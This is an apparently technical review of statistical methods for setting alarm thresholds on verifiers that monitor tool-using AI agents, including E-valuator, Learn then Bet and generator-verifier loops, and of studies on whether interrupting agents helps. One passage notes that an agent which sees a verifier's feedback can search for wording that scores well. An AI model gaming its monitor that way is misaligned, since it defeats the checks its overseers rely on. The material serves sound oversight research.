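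There seems to be no published measurement of how well a trained PRM's step scores are calibrated during tool use, or at least none that is easy to find. *SWE-RM* (2025) uses ECE to assess a reward model for software agents, but on complete runs rather than individual steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines an agent's confidence at each step into one number for the run before measuring calibration, so the result doesn't show which steps had the wrong confidence.

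*SCRIBE* (2026) comes closer to tying scores to success rates. It uses a language model to score each subgoal of a tool-using run from 0 to 3, then adjusts the scores with a lookup table based on how often runs with that score succeeded. Each type of subgoal has its own table, so a 2 for one type can count as much as a 3 for another. The researchers checked 100 subgoals by hand and found no systematic disagreement with the scores, but such a check can't show whether a particular score corresponds to a 70 per cent chance of success.

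An airline could build a similar table for its own agent, with separate rows for searches, cancellations and payments, and for early and late steps. It would need enough completed runs for every row, and new runs whenever the agent's model changed. The table would give the chance of success if the agent continues, but it would not show whether interrupting the agent would improve that chance.

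## Setting a threshold when the score is checked at every step

Even with a calibrated verifier, an alarm can interrupt many good runs, because it gets another chance to go off at every step. If each step of a successful run has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 steps is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Steps in real runs aren't independent, so the rate could be as low as 2 per cent, if the same runs set off the alarm at every step, or as high as 60 per cent, if no run sets it off more than once.

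A cautious operator could divide the allowed false alarm rate equally among the steps. If the limit is 10 per cent over a run of 30 steps, each step gets a third of a per cent, and the total can't exceed 10 per cent however the steps are related. But the operator has to know the maximum number of steps in advance. And if the low scores cluster in the same few runs, the real false alarm rate is far below 10 per cent, and the alarm misses failures it could have caught.

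### The lowest score of each successful run

It works better to set the threshold using whole runs. The alarm goes off if a run's lowest score falls below the threshold, so the operator can collect successful runs in which nobody intervened, record the lowest score of each, and set the threshold so that only 10 per cent of those scores fall below it. The operator doesn't need to know how the steps depend on each other or how long runs last, because the recorded runs already reflect both.

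A small sample can still give a misleading threshold. If the airline has nine successful runs and sets the threshold at the lowest score in any of them, the next successful run has a one in ten chance of scoring lower and causing a false alarm. That chance is an average over all the sets of nine runs the airline might have collected. There is a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) that none of its nine runs comes from the worst-scoring tenth of successful runs, in which case the true false alarm rate is above 10 per cent.

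Sadhuka and colleagues add a safety margin for this. The operator chooses two numbers: α, the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that the threshold will exceed it. The procedure is then:

1. Sort the n successful runs by their lowest score, starting with the least alarming run.
2. Find the smallest rank k for which P[Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k] is at most δ.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest score of the run with rank k.

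The binomial distribution appears because the threshold causes too many false alarms only if at least k of the n runs came from the least alarming 1 − α share of all successful runs. Each run has a probability of 1 − α of coming from that share. Even the most cautious choice, k = n, fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the procedure needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With fewer successful runs than that, it sets the threshold so that the alarm never goes off, which keeps the false alarm rate at zero but misses every failing run.

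In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues gave nine-tenths of the target to α and one-tenth to δ. For a 10 per cent target, α is 0.09 and δ is 0.01, which requires log 0.01 / log 0.91 = 48.8, or 49 successful runs. Their full method sets the threshold using only the successful runs in half of the labelled set. The last column shows roughly how many labelled runs an operator would need if the agent completed half its tasks.

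| Target for false alarms | Successful runs needed for the threshold | Labelled runs needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 49 | 196 |
| 5% | 116 | 464 |
| 1% | 765 | 3,060 |

These are minimums, and a threshold set with the minimum number of runs is fragile. With 49 successful runs, the threshold is the worst score among them, so a single odd run can determine it. The second-worst score can be used only once there are 71 successful runs. With 200, eight of them, or 4 per cent, fall on the wrong side of the threshold, well below the 10 per cent the operator was willing to accept. An operator with few runs therefore gives up some power to detect failing runs in return for the guarantee.

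### How E-valuator combines the scores

The procedure works for any number computed from the scores so far, not only the latest score. The choice affects statistical power, because a threshold on the latest score alone ignores the earlier scores and the step number.

E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, treats the decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in success, and the alternative is that it will end in failure. Raising an alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis. After each step, the method compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

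M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t)

Here p₀ is the distribution of score sequences in failing runs and p₁ the distribution in successful runs. If a sequence occurs in 12 per cent of failing runs and 3 per cent of successful ones, M_t is 4. The alarm goes off when M_t rises above a threshold c.

Nobody knows the two distributions, and estimating them directly would be hard, since a sequence of ten scores can take a huge number of forms. Bayes' rule offers a way round this:

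M_t = (1 − g_t) / g_t × π / (1 − π)

where g_t is the probability of success given the scores so far and π is the agent's overall success rate. Predicting success from a list of scores is an ordinary classification problem. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate logistic regression for each step on half of the labelled runs. If the agent completes 60 per cent of its tasks and the classifier puts the current run's chance at 20 per cent, M_t is 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4, or 6.

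Rearranging the formula shows that M_t exceeds c exactly when

g_t < π / (π + c(1 − π))

The right-hand side is the same at every step, so E-valuator in effect re-estimates the chance of success from the whole history of scores and applies one fixed threshold to that estimate. An operator could leave out the ratio, set the threshold on g_t with the same procedure, and get the same alarms.

### The betting argument, and why the method still needs calibration runs

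The ratio comes from a theory that would, in ideal conditions, supply a threshold without any calibration runs. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at each step that the run will fail. If the run is actually going to succeed, the next score s has distribution p₁, and the gambler's expected money after the next step is

M_{t−1} × Σ p₁(s) × p₀(s)/p₁(s) = M_{t−1} × Σ p₀(s) = M_{t−1}

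(All the probabilities here depend on the earlier scores.) So the game is fair in a successful run, and the gambler can't expect to gain. A quantity that starts at 1 and behaves this way is a *test martingale*. *E-processes* are a somewhat broader class that includes any quantity that never exceeds such a martingale.

*Ville's inequality* limits how often a fair game can produce a large win. If a gambler starts with 1 unit, cannot go into debt, and stops on first reaching 1/α units, their expected money is still at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If M_t behaves like the gambler's money in successful runs, an alarm at M_t ≥ 10 would go off in at most 10 per cent of those runs, however long they last and however often the operator checks.

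In failing runs, the ratio's average logarithm grows at least as fast as that of any other e-process, so the ratio tends to reach a high threshold early.

But this argument requires the true distributions. With estimated ones, the game may no longer be fair, and the gambler may profit from successful runs too. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a version of Ville's threshold, with a random reduction at the last step to catch more failures, and it exceeded its false alarm targets on four of six datasets. They therefore set the final threshold from the highest value of M_t in each successful run, using the half of the labelled data not used to train the classifiers. This step provides the guarantee, which holds even if the classifiers are poor, although poor classifiers catch fewer failures.

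The formula with g_t also shows why a calibrated score doesn't control false alarms. The same false-alarm target corresponds to very different probabilities of success, depending on how often the agent completes its tasks. Under the rule M_t ≥ 10, the alarm goes off when the chance of success falls below 13 per cent for an agent that completes 60 per cent of its tasks, and below 47 per cent for one that completes 90 per cent.

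Sadhuka and colleagues give a more extreme case, even though the score is checked only once. Suppose that out of 20,000 runs, 19,800 have a score of 0.005 and 99 of these succeed, while the other 200 have a score of 0.5 and 100 of these succeed, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. An operator who wants at most 1 per cent false alarms and interrupts every run with a score below 0.01 will interrupt 99 of the 199 successful runs, or about half.

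### Results on six datasets

The tests covered two tool-calling agents, Aviary and OctoTools, and one model that reasons in steps, Claude Sonnet 4. The verifiers performed modestly, with an AUROC of at most 0.70 when averaged over all steps.

| Dataset | Agent | Verifier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.654 | 0.137 |
| GSM8K | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.602 | 0.053 |
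| MedQA (medical examinations) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.700 | 0.021 |
| MATH | Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM from *Math-Shepherd* | 0.692 | 0.184 |
| AIME | Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM from *Math-Shepherd* | 0.624 | 0.083 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM from *Math-Shepherd* | 0.592 | 0.086 |

For each dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues used 20 per cent of the runs for calibration and tested on the rest, averaging over 50 random divisions. E-valuator kept false alarms within the target on all six datasets. A threshold equal to the target did not reliably do so, whether they applied it to the raw score or to a score recalibrated with isotonic regression. The results for HotpotQA with a 40 per cent target show the differences between the rules:

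| Rule | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the raw score drops below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Ville's threshold on the estimated ratio | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Quantile threshold on the raw score | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The quantile threshold on the raw score and E-valuator both kept the false alarm rate within the 40 per cent limit. E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures but raised two and a half times as many false alarms. The quantile threshold's false alarm rate was only 12 per cent, perhaps because a language model that writes its own probabilities tends to repeat a few round numbers, so that many runs share the same lowest score. Some of the gap in power therefore comes from a more conservative threshold, and the table doesn't show how the two methods would compare at the same false alarm rate.

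A 40 per cent target is also very lenient. An airline using it would hand two in five good runs to its staff and would probably switch the alarm off.

On HotpotQA, E-valuator flagged failing runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for the quantile threshold on the raw score. On MATH, with a 30 per cent target, it took 5.5 steps, and the other rules took at least 6.8. Many of the MATH alarms came right after the first step. That may mean the first step often decides the outcome, as Sadhuka and colleagues suggest, or the verifier's score may have reflected how hard the problem was.

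Stopping a run at an early alarm saves tokens. On MATH, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 57 per cent of the problems correctly and used 381,804 tokens. With E-valuator stopping runs, it answered 49 per cent correctly and used 84 per cent of the tokens. The raw, recalibrated and quantile rules needed more than 98 per cent of the tokens for about the same accuracy.

That saving is less impressive when compared with the much simpler policy of skipping problems at random. Skipping 16 per cent of them would also save about 16 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy would fall to about 48 per cent. E-valuator's best result is clearly better than random skipping, as it kept 90 per cent of the original accuracy with 80 per cent of the tokens on one dataset.

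The method needs only the scores and outcomes of past runs, and the calculations take less than a minute on a laptop. On MATH, a few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results, but 100 gave noisier ones. With 100 runs and this agent's success rate, only about 28 successful runs would be left to set the threshold, so a 10 per cent target would produce no alarms.

### How many alarms are correct, and when the guarantee stops applying

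The guarantee limits the share of successful runs that the alarm interrupts, but an operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely that run is to fail, which depends on how often the agent fails overall. With E-valuator's rates on HotpotQA, 1,000 runs by an agent that succeeds half the time would produce 390 correct alarms and 155 false ones, so 72 per cent of the alarms would be correct. If the agent succeeded 90 per cent of the time, there would be 78 correct alarms and 279 false ones, so only 22 per cent would be correct. As the agent improves, a smaller share of alarms will be correct unless the verifier improves as well.

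The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that an operator who worries more about missed failures can swap the two hypotheses and calibrate on failing runs. The procedure then limits the share of failing runs that the alarm misses, but no longer limits the number of false alarms.

The guarantee also does not hold for each kind of task separately. The false alarm rate could be 10 per cent overall but 2 per cent for seat changes and 40 per cent for refunds. New successful runs must resemble the ones used for calibration, so a new agent, verifier or mix of tasks can invalidate the threshold. A change in the success rate alone does not invalidate it if successful runs still produce the same kinds of scores.

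Finally, nobody interrupted the calibration runs. Once an operator warns the agent or undoes a step, later scores come from a different process, so the guarantee covers only the first alarm.

### Readable rules for long coding runs

E-valuator takes the verifier's score as given. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) replaces the score with readable yes-or-no rules, chosen to distinguish successful runs from failing ones. For example, a rule might match when a tool call has failed and the agent has made the same call before. The monitor outputs 1 at any step where at least one rule matches and 0 otherwise.

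A single match means little, because good runs contain failed calls too. The method therefore accumulates evidence in the same way as the gambler. The evidence E starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

exp(λX) / (1 − p + p exp(λ))

where X is the monitor's 1 or 0, p is a reference level for how often the rules match, and λ is the size of the bet. In the experiment, p was 0.78 and λ about 0.33, so a match multiplied the evidence by 1.07 and a step without a match multiplied it by 0.77. One quiet step cancels about four matches. The alarm went off at 100, which takes 73 matches in a row from the start.

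The reference level of 0.78 is halfway between two values from the training runs. In about 90 per cent of the successful runs, the share of matching steps never rose above 0.68 while the alarm was active. In about 40 per cent of the failing runs, it never fell below 0.88.

Chen and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software problems, using a coding agent built on the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral 3. A language model suggested building blocks for the rules, and a search through 5,356 of them produced seven rules about repeated failures, tool errors, and editing and testing activity. They trained the monitor on 180 runs, only 34 of which succeeded, and allowed it to intervene only between steps 50 and 500.

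On the other 120 runs, it stopped 29 of the 98 failing ones and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34 per cent of the tokens. Skipping a third of the tasks at random would have saved about as much but lost about seven solutions instead of three. The share of correct results rose from 18.3 per cent of all runs to 21.6 per cent of those that continued, but the number of solved problems fell from 22 to 19.

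The false alarm rate was 13.6 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent on the training runs. With so few successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent. The alarms were correct 91 per cent of the time, but 82 per cent of all the runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been right nearly as often.

With a perfectly fair bet, the alarm level of 100 would mean a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but that doesn't hold here. When searching for rules, Chen and colleagues separately allowed 10 per cent of successful training runs to fall above the reference range. The guarantee also includes terms for the small sample and for how much the rules would change with different training runs. In return, they can use every run for both learning and calibration, while E-valuator has to split its runs between the two.

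The readable rules help an operator explain why a run stopped. But a monitor that waits at least 50 steps is meant for agents that waste hours, and it would act too late to keep the airline's customer from losing her booking at step 6.

### A threshold that adapts while the model changes

E-valuator and *Learn then Bet* are both fitted to past runs and then stay fixed. An organization that keeps retraining its model can't assume that future runs will be like past ones. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this case. Its example is a hospital that updates a medical question-answering model every week and promises that at most 5 per cent of the answers it releases will fail a rule-based check, such as one on dosage.

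The method keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 thresholds on the model's confidence. The evidence for a threshold grows when an answer that the threshold would have released passes the check, and shrinks much more when such an answer fails. The method certifies a threshold once the evidence for it is strong enough, and the hospital uses the most permissive certified threshold. The method releases no answers until it has certified a threshold.

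Certifying the first threshold this cautiously would take about 2,200 answers in a row without a failure, using the paper's betting rule, a 5 per cent limit and an error probability δ of 0.05. If the model makes mistakes, the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between its failure rate and the limit, so halving the gap takes about four times as many answers.

E-valuator limits the fraction of good runs that it flags, whereas Khosravi and Huo limit the fraction of released answers that fail, which is closer to what a customer experiences. But their guarantee allows the 5 per cent plus a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers. After 100 answers, that factor is still 0.1, twice the limit, so the guarantee is weak early on. It also holds only if the risk of failure rises steadily as the threshold becomes more permissive.

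Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods on eight specialist benchmarks and on models that continued to learn. They report that only their own method always met its guarantee without abstaining entirely.

The method is hard to apply to an agent mainly because it needs a pass-or-fail verdict in every round, and an unfinished run doesn't provide one after each tool call. If staff checked the outcomes promptly, the airline could treat each completed booking change as one round and use the method to adjust its threshold between runs. The hospital wouldn't need a threshold if it got each verdict before the answer went out, because it could withhold every answer that failed.

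### Retrying until the score passes

An alarm that blocks a tool call often leads to another attempt. The agent proposes a cancellation, the score is too low, the agent proposes a different one, and so on until a score is above the threshold. Each attempt is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake, this time by letting a bad call through. If it wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad calls, and the agent makes five independent bad proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

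1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

To keep the chance at 10 per cent over five attempts, the verifier could wrongly pass only about 2 per cent of bad calls.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an agent repeats the same call, it will probably get the same score, so retrying adds little risk. If the agent sees why the verifier rejected its call, it can look for wording that scores well, which may raise the risk above 41 per cent.

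The share of accepted calls that are wrong also depends on how often the agent proposes a correct one. If 20 per cent of proposed calls are correct, a verifier that passes 90 per cent of correct calls and 10 per cent of wrong ones will accept 18 correct calls and 8 wrong ones per 100 proposed, so 31 per cent of the accepted calls are wrong. On a task where only 2 per cent of proposed calls are correct, 84 per cent of the accepted calls are wrong with the same verifier and threshold.

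Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, set the threshold for this situation. They assume a cheap verifier that scores every attempt and a more expensive check that is reliable but too slow to use each time. Their method limits the expected share of accepted proposals that the expensive check would reject. It has three parts:

1. For each attempt, compare its recent scores with those of past proposals that were wrong at the same point in the loop. The new proposal joins the wrong ones in a line-up, and the method spreads 1 unit of money over them, betting most on whichever looks most like a correct proposal. If the new one is also wrong, it should attract no more than its fair share on average.
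2. Divide the total error allowance among the attempts, so that more attempts mean a stricter requirement for each.
3. Use a second set of labelled runs to relax the requirement as far as the target allows, because the division in step 2 is usually too cautious.

The evidence from step 1 is

E = (n + 1) × L_new / (L_new + ΣL_old)

where n is the number of past wrong proposals and L estimates how much more likely the scores are for a correct proposal than for a wrong one. If there are 99 old proposals with an L of 1 and the new one has an L of 25, E is 100 × 25/124, or about 20.

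When an allowance of 10 per cent is spread evenly over 30 attempts, accepting a single proposal requires an E of 300. With 99 old proposals, E can't exceed 100, so the loop would never accept a proposal by itself unless step 3 relaxed the requirement.

The agent may adapt to the verifier's feedback in any way within a run, but the past runs must have come from the same kind of loop so that they contain the same kind of adaptation. An operator who lets the agent see more of the verifier's reasoning, or changes the model that writes the proposals, needs to collect new runs.

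Hegazy and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where the verifier gradually began to reward a wrong target over 50 rounds. With a target error of 10 per cent, the average error was 8.2 per cent. They then applied the method to protein design, with 30 rounds per run, a quick structure-prediction model as the verifier and AlphaFold 3 as the slower check. They had 300 labelled runs for each of two design models. Lowering the target error led to fewer errors and fewer accepted designs. They did not test the method on language agents.

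Under this target, a run in which the loop accepts nothing counts as a run without errors. If the loop accepts a proposal in only half the runs, a target of 10 per cent allows one in five accepted proposals to be wrong. At that acceptance rate, an airline that wanted at most one in ten accepted cancellations to be wrong would have to set the target at 5 per cent.

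## What happens to the agent when an alarm interrupts it

A false alarm doesn't always ruin a good run. The airline's agent might get a needless warning at step 4, search again and still move the customer to Friday. And when an alarm correctly flags a bad step, the agent may make the same mistake on the retry. To find out whether an alarm is worth having, an operator has to compare how often the agent succeeds with and without it.

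### Recoveries, disruptions and the break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same N tasks with and without intervention. Each task falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without intervention | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without intervention | B (disruptions) | D |

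Intervention adds C successes and removes B, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Three rates describe the same result:

- p = (A + C)/N is the failure rate without intervention.
- r = C/(A + C) is the *recovery rate*, the share of failing tasks that intervention rescues.
- d = B/(B + D) is the *disruption rate*, the share of succeeding tasks that it ruins.

Since C/N is p·r and B/N is (1 − p)·d,

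change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate, d/(r + d). Intervention raises the success rate only if the agent fails more often than that.

Vasudev and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Without intervention, the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89 per cent of the time. Intervention rescued 12 per cent of the failures and ruined 56 per cent of the successes. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or 82 per cent, and the predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. Intervention helped even though it ruined more than half of the successes, because successes were so rare.

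The formula's 4.5-point gain only restates the pilot's own result, which was 4.7 points before rounding, so it isn't really a forecast. The percentages fit 150 runs (three per task), in which intervention ruined 9 of 16 successes and turned 16 failures into successes. That net gain of 7 runs has a standard error of about 5 runs, so it could easily be chance.

The full set of 202 tasks, where the agent failed 94 per cent of the time, is the better test. With the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, but undoing the agent's last step, the intervention that did best in the pilot, gained only 1 to 2 points.

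Agents rarely do the same thing twice. If an agent solves a task in the run without intervention and fails it in the run with intervention, the comparison counts a disruption even if the intervention didn't cause the failure. Chance recoveries and chance disruptions tend to cancel in the net change, but they inflate both r and d. An operator can measure this effect by running the agent twice on the same tasks without intervention and counting how many results change.

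The net change can also hide a lot of damage. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an intervention on a small model's decisions about whether to use a tool. The intervention had a net benefit of 55 decisions, but it made 52 of the 93 correct decisions it acted on wrong.

### How the score threshold changes both rates

Operators use the break-even rate to decide whether to use the intervention at all on a set of tasks, whereas the alarm's score threshold applies to a single run. The agent's failure rate does not determine that threshold, so an agent with a failure rate of 89 per cent could have its alarm set at 0.2 or at 0.6.

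The two are connected, because the threshold determines which runs the intervention reaches. If runs without an alarm end as they would have anyway, then

r = power × share of flagged failing runs that intervention rescues

d = false alarm rate × share of flagged successful runs that intervention ruins

Suppose the airline's intervention rescues 30 per cent of the failing runs it interrupts and ruins half of the good ones. The airline's nine recorded runs, four of which failed, then give:

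| Threshold | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 20% | 47% | −1.1 points |
| 0.4 | 15% | 10% | 40% | +1.1 points |
| 0.35 | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | +3.3 points |

The failure rate is 44 per cent throughout. Intervention does harm at a threshold of 0.5 and helps at the other two. It helps most with the alarm that catches the fewest failures.

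When a verifier ranks runs well, a stricter threshold should remove false alarms faster than correct ones, so the ratio of d to r should change. Vasudev and colleagues write that moving the threshold changes how often the critic intervenes but does not change this ratio. Their claim would hold if false alarms and correct alarms always fell in proportion.

### One critic and three agents

In the main experiment, the verifier was a critic with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, labelling each step with the outcome of its run. The critic intervened when its predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, which corresponds to a success score below 0.4.

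Vasudev and colleagues tested two interventions. A *rollback* undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. A *warning* left the action in place and added a message that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. They tested each intervention with raw scores and with temperature-scaled ones, which makes four versions. Each run had at most 15 actions and three interventions.

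| Tasks | Agent | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
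| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even with the best version of the intervention, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA. On HotpotQA, intervention must have made the agent fail at least 40 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. GLM-4.7's score on HotpotQA hardly changed with the same critic and settings.

The smaller differences are less certain. With only 30 tasks, GAIA can't reliably show effects below about 12 points, so only MiniMax's losses are clear. The best result on ALFWorld was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen with warnings based on raw scores (p = 0.014). If that p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, it is slightly above the 0.0125 cutoff set by the paper's correction for testing four versions.

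The critic's AUROC was 0.94, which is why Vasudev and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough. They measured it on 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks. Steps from the same run share an outcome and much of their text, so 0.94 is less certain than the number of steps suggests.

The critic was also a very poor alarm, despite its AUROC. In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs, Qwen received all three permitted interventions in 78. It had solved 58 of the 100 tasks without help, so at least 36 of the 78 runs were on tasks it had solved alone. If the runs with and without intervention started out alike, the false alarm rate was at least 62 per cent (36 of 58). Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the critic.

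The experiment therefore shows that a high AUROC on steps doesn't make an alarm safe. Vasudev and colleagues didn't test an alarm like E-valuator's, with a threshold set on whole runs to limit false alarms, so their result is weaker evidence about that kind.

### Interrupting an agent that already has the answer

In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the undisturbed agent had succeeded by step 0 or 1. One HotpotQA question asks which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened at step 0 and the agent started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the run reached its limit after 18 steps without giving an answer.

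For MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent. A rollback can raise this share even if the agent keeps making the same decisions, because each retry uses up part of the step limit and can trigger another alarm.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening before step 2, which they estimate would recover 2 to 3 points. When they allowed interventions only after step 5, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA was 53 per cent, compared with 51 per cent with the critic's usual timing and 57 per cent without intervention. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the benefit of intervention. The success rate was 5.8 per cent without intervention, 5.8 per cent with late warnings and 4.3 per cent with late rollbacks. A delay that suits questions an agent can answer in one step may be too long for a household task where the agent goes wrong early.

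Early alarms can also interrupt an agent that is about to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop applications. The agents corrected 725 of these errors (52 per cent) without help, often within a few steps. In 172 of the corrected cases, the agent never visibly noticed the mistake. For example, it might keep switching between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product.

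Three computer-use agents corrected between 46 and 66 per cent of their errors, while an agent on a separate set of web tasks corrected 33 per cent. The web data had no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some corrections there. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

Even a perfect error detector would therefore interrupt many agents that didn't need help. But after an error is corrected, the agent may still fail the task. Waiting is also reasonable only when the error does no harm in the meantime. A verifier can wait a few steps if an agent types into the wrong search box, but it has to intervene before an agent cancels the wrong booking.

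### Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9

Vasudev and colleagues also tried other thresholds for Qwen on HotpotQA, using rollbacks and temperature-scaled scores. The score here is a probability of failure, so a higher threshold means fewer interventions.

| Intervene when predicted failure is above | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |
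| Points below no intervention | 6 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

All six results are below the 57 per cent without intervention, but the sweep can't show that 0.7 is the best threshold. It used 100 tasks, and a comparison of this kind has a standard error of about 4 points. With a threshold of 0.6, the same agent with the same settings succeeded 51 per cent of the time in the sweep and 54.7 per cent in the main experiment, a difference larger than the gap between 0.7 and no intervention. Success also falls again at 0.8 and 0.9 for no obvious reason, even though the critic intervenes less there.

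Temperature scaling, which divides the critic's logit by a constant, also effectively raises the intervention threshold, by an amount that differs between agents. For GLM, the constant was 8.81, so the critic's unscaled probability of failure had to exceed 0.97 to pass a threshold of 0.6, and interventions fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For MiniMax, the constant was 1.05, so the unscaled probability only had to exceed 0.605 to pass the same threshold, and interventions hardly changed, from 2.78 to 2.71 per task.

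On ALFWorld, the raw scores worked better for Qwen. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to temperatures fitted on question answering, which suppressed too many useful alarms in a game where the agent nearly always fails. Elsewhere, they say they fitted the temperature on ALFWorld's own validation tasks, so it isn't clear which temperature they used. Either way, an alarm that fires less often isn't an advantage when almost every run needs help.

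### What perfect prediction would achieve

Vasudev and colleagues then calculated the gain from intervening only on tasks the agent would have failed. The disruption rate in that case is zero, so the gain is p·r. On HotpotQA with rollbacks, this is 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax.

This result shows a low ceiling only for this intervention, although they take it as evidence about interventions in general. The rollback rescued about 18 per cent of Qwen's failures. An intervention that rescued half of them could gain more than 20 points.

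They compare this with running each task twice and always choosing the better result. Their table puts the gain at 11.0 points for Qwen, 6.7 for GLM and 11.0 for MiniMax, although the text says 11 to 17. When both runs were undisturbed, an ordinary second attempt solved more of the failed tasks than a rollback did. Gains in practice would be smaller, because a real verifier doesn't always choose the better run. When a task's two runs had different results, the critic chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

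The paper recommends choosing among complete runs instead of intervening whenever d/r, the disruption rate divided by the recovery rate, is above 1. It also reports that this ratio was below 1 wherever intervention helped on ALFWorld, but in the pilot it was 0.56/0.12, or 4.7. The claim is true only of the counts, which were 9 disruptions and 16 recoveries. Following the advice as written would have ruled out intervention in the one setting where it seemed to work.

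The separate recovery and disruption figures for HotpotQA and GAIA are also hard to use. For MiniMax, an appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged. But the paper also reports large losses for MiniMax and a ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery. The success rates still show that interruptions badly hurt MiniMax's performance, but an operator shouldn't copy the published values of r and d.

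### Restarting with the earlier work at hand

Other studies report gains from intervention, but they use different agents and tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Vasudev and colleagues. Comparisons within a study, where only one part of the intervention changes, are more informative.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Their monitor has 0.6 billion parameters, the same number as the critic of Vasudev and colleagues. The monitor learned from the outcomes of runs and from how many of the failing tests each intermediate version of the code fixed. It never raises an alarm in the first 20 steps, and a single suspicious step isn't enough to trigger one.

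After an alarm, the same agent starts again with an empty history. It can inspect and apply the code changes from its earlier run, but they are not applied at first, and the instructions describe them as unverified. The agent can therefore keep useful work without inheriting the reasoning behind it.

As a control, Wang and colleagues also tried a *cold restart*, where the new run gets nothing from the old one. They tested Qwen3.6-27B on 100 tasks with five runs each, and the agent solved 66.6 per cent without intervention. With a target of 25 per cent false alarms, the published percentages correspond to alarms in 114 failing runs and 80 successful ones:

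| After the alarm | Failing runs rescued | Successful runs lost | Success rate | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with earlier changes available | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% | 10% |
| Cold restart | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% | 32% |

The last column follows from the formula. The agent fails 33.4 per cent of its tasks, so a cold restart barely breaks even. A restart with the earlier changes is worthwhile even for a much better agent, mainly because it loses few good runs. Both cases had the same alarms, so the 5-point gap comes from what happens after them.

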